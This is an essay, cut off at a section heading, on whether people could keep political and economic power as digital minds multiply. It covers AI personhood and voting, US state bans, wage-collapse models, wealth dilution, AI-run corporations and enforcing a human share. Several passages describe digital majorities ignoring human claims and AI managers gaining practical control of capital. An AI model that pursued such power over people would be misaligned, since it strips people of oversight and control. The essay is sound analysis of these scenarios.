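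Shulman and Bostrom test a rule for digital minds by asking whether people would accept it for humans with the same abilities. If parents could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, societies would probably require bonds or permits. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would probably stop them from winning elections that way. Vote-sharing and limits on reproduction therefore pass the test, but a human-only franchise fails because it would also exclude an emulated person who had never made a copy and who thought and felt exactly as before.

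Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a digital mind might have a claim to citizenship even if it felt nothing. They start from the philosopher John Rawls's view that a person in the political sense needs two capacities. One is a sense of justice, the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other is the ability to form, revise and pursue an idea of what makes a life worthwhile, which Rawls called a conception of the good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that an AI without conscious experience could in principle have both, although no current system does.

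Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider adding consciousness as a third requirement but reject it. Nobody can prove to every reasonable sceptic that they are conscious, so a consciousness test would require AI systems to provide evidence that people can't provide about themselves. It would also make citizenship depend on an official inspection of someone's inner life, which they think a liberal state should not carry out.

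Yet they don't conclude that artificial persons should have the same rights as people. Beings that can copy themselves, survive indefinitely and work much faster than people would need different things from a society, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think a mixed society would need new principles of justice. They leave open whether people and artificial persons should live under one constitution or as two separate peoples. Two constitutions would solve the voting problem, since each population would count only its own votes. But, as *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warned, a clear legal line between the populations could make people an easier target.

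### Justice between unequal powers

In what Rawls called the circumstances of justice, people have roughly similar physical and mental powers, so none can dominate the rest. Each is vulnerable to attack, and the others can block any one person's plans if they act together. Resources are scarce enough to make cooperation worthwhile, but not so scarce that it breaks down. Under these conditions, even self-interested people have a reason to accept fair rules.

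Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that the same reason would move artificial persons. Even one with only human abilities could easily copy itself, be in many places at once and outlive everyone it dealt with. It might be able to cooperate on fair terms but have no need to, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar recall Aristotle's remark that gods don't need to live in a city.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume described the extreme case in *Of Justice*, a section of his 1751 *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. He imagines rational creatures who live among people but are too weak in body and mind ever to resist or make people feel their resentment. He thinks people would owe them gentle treatment but not justice. The creatures could own nothing against their masters' wishes, and only "our compassion and kindness" would protect them. Hume argues that rules of justice exist because they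 are useful to those who keep them, and the strong would gain nothing by keeping them in this case.

Today's AI systems are in the position of Hume's creatures, because their owners can delete them at will. If a digital majority became strong enough, people would be in that position instead. So anyone who defends human privilege by arguing that people are in charge gives digital minds the same argument to use later. Shulman and Bostrom similarly object that theories that base people's share on their bargaining power come close to saying that might makes right.

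People would do better to base their claims on capacities they will still have when they are weak. On Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's account, a person has valid claims because of the two capacities Rawls described, and being outnumbered doesn't remove them. In return, people would have to recognise the claims of any digital mind with the same capacities, even while that mind was powerless. That exchange is a good reason not to base human privilege on strength. But a digital majority could accept that people had valid claims and still ignore them, as people have often done to one another.

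Hume's examples give little reason to rely on kindness. He says that Europeans imagined themselves as far above the native peoples of America as people are above animals, and threw off the restraints of both justice and humanity. He is more hopeful about women. He says that men, if united, were strong enough to keep women in a kind of slavery, but that women could usually "break the confederacy" through their influence over individual men. This was too optimistic about Hume's own Britain, where a husband controlled most of his wife's property. But the idea is close to Hanson's, since a weaker group with friends and partners throughout the stronger one may be able to divide it.

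### The law in late 2026

A legal person is anyone or anything that can have legal rights and duties. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a report on recent US bills, notes that corporations are legal persons too, and that they can own property and sign contracts but cannot vote. AI systems are not legal persons under current US law.

Four US states have passed laws denying legal personhood to AI: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. According to AI Frontiers, legislators have introduced such bills in twelve states since 2022. The earliest laws were not mainly about AI. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* reports that Idaho's also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment, and that Utah's adds plants and the weather. Tennessee's short amendment, recorded in Legilist's *SB 837*, excludes artificial intelligence,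 algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's laws.

Other bills go further. Missouri's *HB 1746* would declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes under state law and bar them from marrying. Ohio's bill would also declare them non-sentient, and was still in committee in June 2026, according to Ungovr, a catalogue of AI laws. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* reports that a legislator there has requested a bill for 2027, mainly so that criminals can't blame an AI for what they did with it.

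Sponsors are mostly concerned with religion, human accountability and the safety of children, but the fear of losing status to machines also appears. Tammy Nichols, who sponsored Idaho's law, said she didn't want children to be "inferior to artificial intelligences".

Hoel and Aguirre (2026) make a fuller case against AI personhood in *The Rights Monster*, arguing that human-like rights require a consciousness that can ground personhood. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that any consciousness they had would be of the wrong kind, particularly because the most advanced systems increasingly work as swarms. AI Frontiers considers the bans premature. It accepts that legal rights could help a rogue AI gain wealth and power, but argues, much as Barnett does, that they might also give an AI more reason to obey the law. It adds that voting might teach an AI civic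 norms. Nobody yet has evidence for or against voting having this effect, and a mistake could be hard to reverse.

The bans change little for now, since AI systems had no rights to lose. Their main effect, according to AI Frontiers, is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative. They also reach well beyond elections by ruling out the property and contract rights on which Barnett, Salib and Goldstein rely. But Tennessee's sponsors wanted corporations to keep their legal personhood, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), and AI Frontiers also points out that the bans don't settle whether AI agents could run a corporation. If they could, digital minds might control property through companies without being persons themselves.

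Any of the four states could repeal its ban by passing another law. While only humans vote, the ban at least requires them to make that choice openly. If digital minds ever gained a majority of the votes, they could repeal the ban like any other law.

### Who would enforce human privilege

Even an all-human electorate would depend on digital minds if those minds did most of the work of officials, police and soldiers. Bostrom and Shulman propose building AI security forces only under the joint control of several groups in society, with safeguards against a coup. That could stop one faction from seizing power, but it would help less if nearly all digital officials wanted the same change.

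Designers might create digital minds that wanted to uphold human privilege. Otherwise, that privilege would depend largely on whether the rules protecting it also served digital minds that cared nothing for people. Limits on copying minds to gain votes could do so. Suppose two digital blocs have 500 billion voters each. If either can double its numbers before an election, the other has to do the same, and both pay for another 500 billion minds without gaining an advantage. Each would be better off if both obeyed a limit, so each has a reason to report the other's cheating, which would also benefit people.

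A human-only franchise gives digital minds no reason to support it, since all of them are worse off under it. It would also set the two populations against each other over who rules, with nearly all the capable agents on the digital side.

Some of the digital population might support a human veto. In the example with 60, 38 and 2 votes, the bloc of 38 has no power with or without the veto. But if humans could block a law, that bloc could ask them to stop the bloc of 60 from taking its property, and might offer to defend the human chamber in return. It would have less reason to do so if it expected to become the majority.

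## Would a digital economy still need people?

People could more easily defend any political privilege if the digital economy could not run without their work. In Mohseni's model, trade can protect people only while AI produces noticeably less without them. Economists disagree about whether AI that did every job better than a person could still produce noticeably less without people.

### Comparative advantage

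A worker has a comparative advantage in whatever they do best relative to the other things they could do, even if someone else does it better. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics writer Noah Smith (2024), gives the example of a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary. He still hires one because his time is worth far more when he spends it on deals.

Smith applies this reasoning to computing power. In his example, a fixed amount of computing can produce $1,000 of value in a medical appointment or $2,000 in electrical engineering, while a human doctor produces $200 of value in the same appointment. Using the computing for medicine would give up $2,000 to gain $1,000. It makes more sense for the AI to do the engineering and the doctor to see the patient, even though the AI is five times better at medicine. Smith thinks rich customers in a society that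 produced $10 million per person would pay $2,000 for that appointment without hesitation.

The argument depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people. Computing power is such a limit, since human brains and muscles don't use any, but energy isn't, because people and machines both need it. If owners could make more AI just by using more energy, they might bid up the price of energy until people could no longer afford fuel or food. Smith gives the example of the Colorado River, where farms use most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short.

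He doubts that energy is the main limit on computing. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something else must be making chips expensive. He also expects governments to step in before people starve. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that good jobs were only a possibility and called for a legal limit on the land and energy that data centres use. Such a limit would be least reliable in a country where most voters or officials were digital.

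### What full automation would do to pay

Comparative advantage means that people could always do something useful, but it doesn't determine what they would earn. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that comparative advantage could hold even if people had only a few leftover jobs at a fraction of today's wages.

Pay can't stay above what it costs to get the same work from a machine. If the computing that replaces an hour of someone's work costs $20, an employer will pay that person up to $20. If the cost falls to $0.20, nobody will pay more than that, however useful the work is. The worker still has a comparative advantage and can still find a job, but the wage won't support them if they need $1 an hour to live.

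Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives this limit in a general model of the economy. He assumes that AI can do all valuable work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Wages then converge to the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. They stay above zero because that computing power has other valuable uses. But total output keeps growing with computing power, so workers' share of income approaches zero.

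Smith replies to this kind of argument that no amount of computing would make comparative advantage irrelevant. In Smith's view, more AI makes society richer, a richer society spends more on AI's best uses, and diverting AI to anything else becomes more expensive. However, the cost of diverting a little computing depends on the value of the least valuable job computing already does, which may fall as computing becomes abundant. In the medical example, a fifth of the computing would replace the doctor's $200 of work. Nobody would use it that way while it could earn $400 in engineering. If its best alternative use earned only $100, the doctor could charge no more than $100. In Restrepo's basic model, the price of computing settles at a constant level even though output grows forever.

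Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the path to full automation by dividing work into many small tasks, ordered by how much computing a machine needs for each. The tasks depend on one another, so a shortage of one holds back the rest. As long as plenty of tasks can be done only by people, people earn more than machines. Once few such tasks are left, some people have to compete with machines for tasks that both can do, and everyone's pay falls to what a machine earns. In one calculation, wages start to fall when machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks, and have dropped by 85 per cent by the time machines can do 91 per cent.

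| Scenario | How fast machines take over tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The tasks left to people shrink by 1% a year and never run out | They rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
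| Bout of automation | Many tasks at first, then a long tail of difficult ones | They collapse, then begin to recover around year 9 |

With the values Korinek and Suh use, wages collapse to a little over a third of their starting level. Restrepo, by contrast, finds that total wages end up higher than before AI. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so the rest of the economy has to offer them at least as much.

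The two results are compatible, because Restrepo compares against an economy with no computing. Korinek and Suh start from one full of machines that already make human labour scarce and well paid. In their model, too, wages collapse only to what people would earn if machines could do nothing, so neither result rules out a fall from today's wages.

Restrepo's protection also requires that people can get the land, energy and materials they need in their zone. He acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for these resources. Korinek and Suh find that if a tenth of all income goes to a fixed resource such as minerals, wages peak after about 10 years and fall to the machine level after 25, even under business as usual. A general fall in wages from $20 to $0.20 an hour would therefore require people to be short of something besides computing, which is very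 close to Smith's exception for energy. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) cite a related argument by Barnett that people have a biological minimum wage because they have to eat, while AIs can keep working for less.

Restrepo thinks this danger is limited because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. In his model of an economy where AI does scientific research, wages also rise with technology, though more slowly than output. On these assumptions, people might live well from their work, but that work would be a tiny part of the economy and they could gain little by withholding it.

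### Work that machines might leave to people

Some customers may want a person even when a machine could do the job. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued that people's care for one another gives them a lasting advantage over AI. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society reserves for people, such as the work of priests and judges. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even if full automation were technically possible.

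Restrepo is more sceptical. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. He thinks enough computing could make up for any missing human touch, so the cost of that computing still limits what a person can charge. People might still do much of the work in hospitality, the arts and the courts, because economic growth doesn't depend on it. But this work would stay unautomated because plenty of people were already available to do it cheaply, so wages there would be lower than the cost of automation.

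Restrepo's limit wouldn't apply to a customer who specifically wanted a human priest, since no amount of computing would provide one. But if people sell haircuts and sermons to one another, they have nothing more to withhold from digital minds. They would gain bargaining power only if digital minds also wanted human company or human performances, and most digital minds may not.

New kinds of work could also appear. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argued in 2018 that technology destroys some tasks and creates others in which people have an advantage. Smith cites digital media marketing and dance therapy as recent occupations, and notes that the median American earned about 50 per cent more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation. Korinek and Suh answer that new jobs mostly recombine old mental operations. Writing instructions for an AI, for example, involves choosing a goal, drafting, reading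 the result and deciding whether to try again. A machine that could already do each of these could learn the new job quickly. The historical record is therefore much less reassuring about machines that can do everything people do than about machines that can do only some of it.

The law could require a human to make certain decisions, such as sentencing a criminal or approving a power station. These officials could then delay things that digital minds wanted. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation in this way can bring workers large gains, but that society gives up a growing fraction of its output. The pressure to repeal such rules would grow with that loss.

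### Who holds the chokepoint

Being needed as a group doesn't necessarily help anyone in it. Suppose an AI needs one crew to run its power supply and values that work at 100 units. Five equally good crews are available, and each could earn 2 units elsewhere. If one crew asks for 50, another will offer to do the work for 40, and the bidding will continue until the price is about 2. The five crews could demand far more if they bargained together, but a sixth crew that refused to join them would bring the price back down.

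Mohseni proves that identical suppliers in general undercut each other in this way. To avoid this, suppliers need a chokepoint, meaning control over something the AI can't get from anyone else.

Korinek and Suh's model shows that workers' individual pay can differ greatly from their collective importance. In an invented case calculated from their formulas, machines can do 95 per cent of tasks, there are ten units of machinery for each unit of labour, and tasks depend strongly on one another. Wages have already fallen to the machine level. If half of all workers went on strike, the others could move to the tasks that machines can't do, and output would drop by only about 5 per cent. If nine-tenths went on strike, it would drop by about 60 per cent, and if everyone did, production would stop. People could therefore have enormous leverage even when each of them was easy to replace, but nearly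 all of them would have to act together to use it, including those whom the digital side offered high pay to keep working.

A small group can stay above its pre-AI baseline more easily than everyone else can. In an example that Mohseni computes, an elite that controls the computing or other supplies AI depends on stays above its baseline until the AI is nearly independent, even if the AI doesn't care about people at all. Everyone else falls below theirs much earlier unless the AI cares about them. Governments that restrict the chip supply might therefore preserve human leverage without giving most people any of it.

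Some chokepoints would also last longer than others. Korinek and Suh expect chips and the machines that make them to be scarce in the short term, but both can eventually be made in larger numbers, unlike rare minerals, land and sunlight. People who control those fixed resources may keep their leverage through ownership after human work has lost its value.

### What happened to working horses

The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull as well as before, and they still had a comparative advantage in it. According to Smith, their food had become cheaper. But they also needed stables on urban land and people to look after them, and once motor vehicles were available, owners had more profitable uses for that land and labor.

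The decline of working horses shows that a comparative advantage can be worth less than the upkeep of whoever has it, but it doesn't show that the same would happen to people. Horses couldn't own property, vote or retrain for other work. Their owners decided whether they lived and bred, so the population could shrink within a few decades simply because breeders produced fewer foals. People can own the machines that replace them and make laws about how those machines are used, although they might lose either ability.

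Horse numbers have also recovered, though only to a fraction of their former level. The American Horse Council estimated that the country had about 9 million horses in 2005, mostly for recreation and showing. Owners keep these horses because they enjoy them, so in Mohseni's terms the recovery came from care, which did not protect the horses that nobody wanted.

### Governments that don't need their taxpayers

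Work also gives people political influence, because governments tax it. Drago and Laine expect large companies to use AI first in place of new junior staff, then to replace their middle ranks, until some eventually run without any human employees. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect states that no longer profit from ordinary people to neglect them, as some oil-rich states do. They call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse of countries that depend on oil or minerals.

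A 2001 study by the political scientist Michael Ross, which Mohseni also cites, provided much of the evidence for the political side of the resource curse. Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil and mineral exports tended to be less democratic. The explanations he examined included low taxes, which give citizens less reason to demand a say, and oil money spent on security forces.

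Other researchers dispute the effect. Comparing countries at a single point in time can mislead, because a country may be poor and autocratic for older reasons and depend on oil only because it has few other industries. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo instead followed countries over long periods, often starting before they had significant resource income. They found no general tendency for this income to make countries less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appears only from about the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil from foreign companies and began to keep most of the revenue.

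If Andersen and Ross are right, a resource does political damage when its income goes straight to the government. Income from AI would go first to whoever owned the computing, so its effect on politics might depend on whether a state owned AI companies or had to bargain with them over taxes. Existing institutions seem to matter too, since Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Some Gulf monarchies provide generously for their citizens but give them little power, and people in that position would be comfortable but not secure.

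Even an oil state needs soldiers, police and engineers. If AI did their work as well, people could lose more leverage than in any of the countries these studies cover.

### How dependent AI still is

The share of work that AI does is a poor guide to how independent it is of people. In the strike example, machines could do 95 per cent of all tasks and still produce nothing without people. Their independence would stay near zero until they could do the last essential task, and could then rise very quickly. To measure this independence, researchers would have to find out what would fail, and how soon, if people stopped working in chip factories, power stations, mines and AI laboratories. Mohseni's 2026 paper recommends monitoring this kind of dependence but doesn't measure it.

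Restrepo cites an estimate by the research project AI Impacts that all the world's AI chips could perform about 10²¹ operations per second in early 2023. Estimates for one human brain range from about 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸, so those chips matched between a thousand and a million brains. The stock of chips has grown rapidly since then, but the 2023 figure gives a rough idea of how far computing had to grow before it could replace billions of workers.

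Restrepo's formula gives the largest share of income that workers could receive. Under Shiller's moderate projection of 3 × 10²⁵ operations per second in 2050, eight billion people could earn at most about 21 per cent of all income if replacing a person takes 10¹⁵ operations per second. If it takes 10¹⁸, the limit is above 99 per cent and has almost no effect. Because the computing needed to replace a person is so uncertain, people could be either marginal or dominant in 2050. Better software could also reduce that requirement well below what a brain uses.

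Physical work may keep AI dependent on people for longer. Mohseni thinks the dependence would end only if AI could do all human work and robots ran the whole supply chain for computing. Drago and Laine judged in 2025 that robots capable of most manual work were further away than AI that could do office jobs. If that is still true, a digital population might do nearly all the world's research and management while relying on people to mine copper and repair power lines. Those people would have a strong bargaining position if they could organise, but only until robots could do their jobs.

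## Would people keep their share of wealth if property were respected?

Once robots could do those jobs too, most people would have to live on what they owned. Hanson expects that to be enough. The objections to his view so far have mostly been about theft, but people could also lose nearly all of their share of the world's wealth without theft, because the wealth of owners who save more or earn higher returns grows faster.

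### How a share shrinks

In a hypothetical case, people start with 99 per cent of all wealth and digital owners with 1 per cent. Capital earns 30 per cent a year, compounding continuously. People spend half their return and digital owners reinvest all of theirs, so human wealth grows at 15 per cent a year and digital wealth at 30 per cent. After *t* years, the ratio of human to digital wealth is 99 × *e*^(−0.15*t*). The two shares are equal after about 31 years, and people hold 1 per cent after about 61.

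| Years | People's share | Human wealth, as a multiple of its starting level | Total wealth, as a multiple of its starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 | 1 |
| 31 | 50% | 99 | 196 |
| 61 | 1% | 9,800 | 970,000 |
| 92 | 0.01% | 970,000 | 9.4 billion |

By year 61, people have almost ten thousand times as much wealth as they started with and can spend almost ten thousand times as much each year. But their share of all wealth has fallen by 98 percentage points because the digital population's wealth has grown much faster.

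A difference in returns has the same effect. If people also reinvested everything but earned 30 per cent a year while digital owners earned 35, the two groups would hold equal shares after about 92 years.

### Ramsey's conjecture

In 1928 the mathematician and economist Frank Ramsey suggested that differences in patience would eventually divide society into the thrifty, living in bliss, and everyone else, living at subsistence. Robert Becker proved in 1980 that this holds once an economy is in a steady state. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved that the economy always reaches that steady state, at least in models where time is continuous.

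Mitra and Sorger assume a fixed number of households that live forever, earn the same wage, foresee prices correctly and cannot borrow. They differ in the return they need to put off spending. Each extra unit of capital adds less to output than the one before, so returns fall as capital accumulates. Suppose one household needs 3 per cent a year and another needs 5. Once returns settle below 5 per cent, the second household prefers to spend its capital, while the first keeps its own as long as returns are at least 3 per cent. In the model, the most patient household, which needs the lowest return, owns all the capital after a finite time, and everyone else lives on wages.

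If wages had fallen below the cost of living, that outcome would be disastrous for less patient people, and worse if they could borrow. Truman Bewley showed in 1982 that with borrowing, they end up consuming nothing, because they have already pledged their future wages to lenders.

This result does not hold in every model. When time moves in separate steps, every less patient household still runs out of capital again and again, but economists have found cases in which such households keep acquiring some afterwards, so the most patient one never owns everything for good. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, study an economy where newcomers keep arriving with no wealth. They find that the most patient may own everything or share ownership with others, and that public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy for capital can move the economy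 from the first outcome to the second.

In the invented case, returns stay at 30 per cent no matter how much capital there is. That is more plausible if robots can build more robots. With constant returns, impatient owners keep getting richer, but their share of total wealth still approaches zero.

The patient owners could also be human. Suppose that 1 per cent of human wealth in the invented case belongs to people who reinvest everything. The human share then levels off at just under 50 per cent instead of falling to zero, but that small group holds nearly all of it. The total human share would therefore be a poor measure of how most people were doing.

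### Share of wealth and standard of living

People's share of wealth matters most for their influence. With 1 per cent of all wealth, they would struggle to outbid digital owners for companies, newspapers or politicians' attention. Their living standards depend instead on what their wealth can buy, and people in the hypothetical case seem at first to do extremely well.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi says he would happily accept freedom from ageing and a thousand times today's wealth while others owned galaxies, as long as the political system was stable. But he acknowledges that people are often right to fear inequality, because great wealth tends to turn into power.

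A second problem is that some prices could rise faster than people's wealth. Factories can produce more clothes and medicines as the economy grows, but the amount of land on Earth hardly changes. If landowners keep receiving the same fraction of all income, rents grow as fast as the economy. In the invented case, rents would be 970,000 times as high after 61 years, while people's incomes would be only 9,800 times as high. People could then afford about a hundredth as much land as before. A household that first spent a tenth of its budget on land would then need almost ten times its entire budget to rent the same plot. How much people can buy of anything in fixed supply depends on their share of total wealth, even if they can buy far more of other things.

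In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) estimate that about 5 per cent of world income goes to natural resources, excluding urban land, which is valuable mainly because other people live nearby. They think this share may stay low for a long time, but would approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories filled the world. If the supply of resources were fixed, rents would rise as fast as total income even with the share constant at 5 per cent. New sources of energy, or of materials in space, would slow the rise. People who owned the land they lived on would be safe from higher rents, unless a property tax based on market value forced them to sell.

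### Why old wealth might count for more than ever

Money often fails to buy talent today. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had far more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX is now well ahead. Drago and Laine expect AI to remove this obstacle, because anyone who can pay for the computing will be able to run as many copies of the best researcher or manager as they want. A talented person with no money could then rarely beat a rich competitor, and the already wealthy would keep their lead.

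Trammell and Patel argue that the lead would also grow. In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty claimed that inequality tends to increase without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past, because extra tools are of little use without extra workers to use them. As the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. Capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between about 20 and 40 per cent. If robots could use the extra tools, returns would not fall in this way, and inequality would grow as Piketty claimed.

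Ownership is already very unequal. The wealthiest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. The poorer half hold about 50 per cent of their wealth in housing, and a cheap house contributes nothing to an automated economy. Some of the fastest growth may come from private companies, which small investors can rarely buy into. These companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent now.

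Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for US income before redistribution, and the highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation could push the coefficient to about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, and higher still if they didn't.

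Differences in attitudes to risk would also make owners' wealth diverge. Trammell and Patel point out that if everyone saves equally and has the same opportunities, nearly all wealth eventually goes to those who invest roughly according to the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Suppose an investment doubles the stake 60 per cent of the time and loses it the rest of the time. An investor who stakes a fifth of their wealth every year grows richer by about 2 per cent a year in the long run. One who stakes nothing gains nothing, and one who stakes half loses about 3 per cent a year, even though the odds are favourable.

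The economist Brian Albrecht (2026) doubts that capital would take nearly all income. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, he argues that this could happen only if machines became perfect substitutes for workers, or if returns stayed high enough to attract more saving no matter how much capital already existed. A shortage of land could stop capital's share from rising further once it reached 60 or 70 per cent. Rapid progress also makes machines obsolete sooner, so investors need higher returns to keep replacing them. These are good reasons to doubt the extreme outcome, but a shortage of land would help only landowners.

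Zvi's main criticism is that Trammell and Patel assume the owners will be human. If AIs can own capital, the AIs that aim for the highest returns will end up with almost all of it. The patient heirs whom Trammell and Patel expect to own nearly everything would then be AIs.

### Why new wealth might displace it

Landed aristocrats became minor figures in most industrial countries within 100 to 200 years of the industrial revolution, often without violence, even though they began with most of the capital, control of politics and the money that factories and railways required. Beren Millidge thinks human owners would likewise become minor figures, for several reasons.

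Even if property were respected, people could lose their share of wealth if the valuable kinds of capital changed, as they did when factories replaced land. The next kind could be computing power, AI systems or something nobody has thought of yet. Buying a little of everything wouldn't solve this, because most growth comes from new firms, and an investor who holds today's companies misses them. Even now, nobody can buy a share of every start-up in Silicon Valley, and some of the best new firms need so little outside money that their founders keep most of the ownership.

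Millidge also argues that human owners could not capture all the value AIs create. Feudal landlords captured nearly all the value their tenants produced, because they knew what each field would yield and set the rent to match. They didn't know how much a factory site was worth to an industrialist, so industrialists kept much of the gain. An AI that rented machines from people would likewise know far more than the owners about what it could earn.

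Even small losses in each round of growth would erode people's share of wealth. If new owners took 1 per cent of that share each round, it would halve in 69 rounds. Millidge thinks existing owners receive less than half the value that growth creates. If people lost half their share each round, they would have less than 1 per cent of their original share after seven rounds. Faster growth makes each round shorter, so these losses would happen sooner.

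This calculation is too pessimistic if wealth also flows back to people. Suppose that each round people lose 1 per cent of their share but gain 0.1 per cent of what AIs own, through gifts, taxes or good investments. Their share then settles at about 9 per cent.

Much of Millidge's disagreement with Trammell and Patel depends on whether AI entrepreneurs have owners. Trammell and Patel expect new fortunes to stop displacing old ones once entrepreneurs are "pieces of capital", since whatever an AI founder earns will go to its owner. Millidge considers independent AIs that keep some of their earnings. Someone with no shares and no access to private firms has much the same outlook in both cases.

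### How AIs could come to own assets

The most direct route would be a law that lets AIs own property, as Barnett and others propose. Arbel and colleagues suggest a more limited change, a new kind of company called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Identifiable people would own it and AIs would run it. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Its owners would give a digital key to an AI manager, which could pass on narrower permissions to other AIs, such as the authority to make purchases up to $100. Banks and trading partners would check an AI's permissions before dealing with it.

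People would still legally own everything in an A-corp, but the manager would decide how to use it. Arbel and colleagues expect some AIs to work in return for being able to spend part of the company's resources on their own goals. An owner who disliked this could take out all the money and close the company, but if the company was doing well, the owner might earn more by letting the AIs keep spending some of its resources. Millidge notes that shareholders already have little control over managers who know the business better, and expects AIs to gain practical control long before they own most of the capital.

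Existing law already allows software to govern some legal entities. Delaware requires company directors to be natural persons, but Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations that make decisions through software. Tennessee does so even though it has barred AIs from being legal persons.

Arbel and colleagues concede that A-corps could come to control much of the economy, but reply that the gains from automation may otherwise go to a few AI developers. Governments could tax A-corps, keep them out of critical industries or let them grow only if they had a good record. These measures depend on governments that answer to people and can make AIs obey.

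### Ways to keep a human share, and who would enforce them

A collective fund could own part of the whole economy on everyone's behalf. It could hire the best advisers and buy into private firms, which small savers cannot do. Trammell and Patel suggest making it easier to pool small savings and pushing fast-growing firms to sell shares to the public. They also mention Bostrom's proposal to merge the leading AI projects into a few publicly traded companies that governments would regulate like utilities. A fund would bring ordinary people's returns closer to those of the rich. But if it paid out half its earnings, it would shrink relative to digital wealth exactly as people's wealth does in the invented case. To keep up with new industries, it would probably need a law that made every new firm issue shares to it. The government would have to enforce that law and resist spending the fund.

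An inalienable endowment would give each person an income-producing asset that they could not sell, pledge or give away. Trammell and Patel consider a similar rule, a cap on how fast people can spend what they own, because a family that used up its capital in an automated economy could probably never earn it back. An endowment would also protect people from AIs that were very good at persuading them to sell. Courts would enforce it by refusing to recognise any sale, including disguised ones such as a loan whose repayments matched the endowment's income. An endowment would not prevent dilution, because a person can keep every share they own while those shares become a smaller fraction of the economy.

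Taxing digital wealth would counter dilution directly, and a low rate could be enough. If digital owners in the invented case paid 1.5 per cent of their wealth each year, a twentieth of their return, and people reinvested the proceeds, the human share of wealth would settle at 10 per cent. If people spent the proceeds instead, the tax would have to be 15 per cent a year to stop their share from falling.

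A tax on capital would be hard to collect because investors can put their money elsewhere. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal holdings in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If capital earns 5 per cent a year and the investor puts all new money into the other country, that country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after roughly a decade. If capital earns 100 per cent, this takes a year. Digital owners could also move to international waters or into space. Nearly every government would have to adopt the tax, and a country that refused might soon grow too powerful to punish. Land can't be moved, but a tax on natural resources can't raise more than those resources earn, which is now about 5 per cent of income. Albrecht adds that as long as human work still matters, taxing capital leaves workers with less equipment and lowers their wages.

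Trammell and Patel hope voters could keep enough power to impose such taxes, partly because advanced technology may enable many people to do great damage. A commenter on their essay replies that an engineered virus threatens people far more than it does data centres, and that a state facing such a threat would have good reason to keep its population small and tightly controlled.

Trusts that reinvest would address the cause of dilution in the invented case, where people's spending rises as fast as their wealth. Suppose a trust held all human wealth, paid out the same amount as before in the first year and then raised payments by only 10 per cent a year. People's share would never fall below about 96 per cent, and after 61 years they would still spend about 460 times as much as at the start. Spending half their return would instead give them a nearly ten-thousandfold increase, so beneficiaries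 would have a strong incentive to break up the trust. The trust would also have to earn as much as digital owners do, and AIs would probably manage the trust.

Trustees and courts would have to resist pressure from the beneficiaries for generations. The law has allowed similar arrangements before, such as the fee tail, under which land passed down within a family and no heir could sell it outright. Most Western countries abolished fee tails one to two centuries ago, and a later legislature, human or digital, could abolish such trusts too.

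## Can a promise made while people are strong bind a stronger digital majority?

A later legislature can abolish a trust because nothing outside the legislature stops it. Most protections people might arrange while they still control AI have the same weakness. People can get good terms while digital minds need or fear them, but they would have to rely on those terms after digital minds no longer do.

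### Why a rising power cannot promise enough

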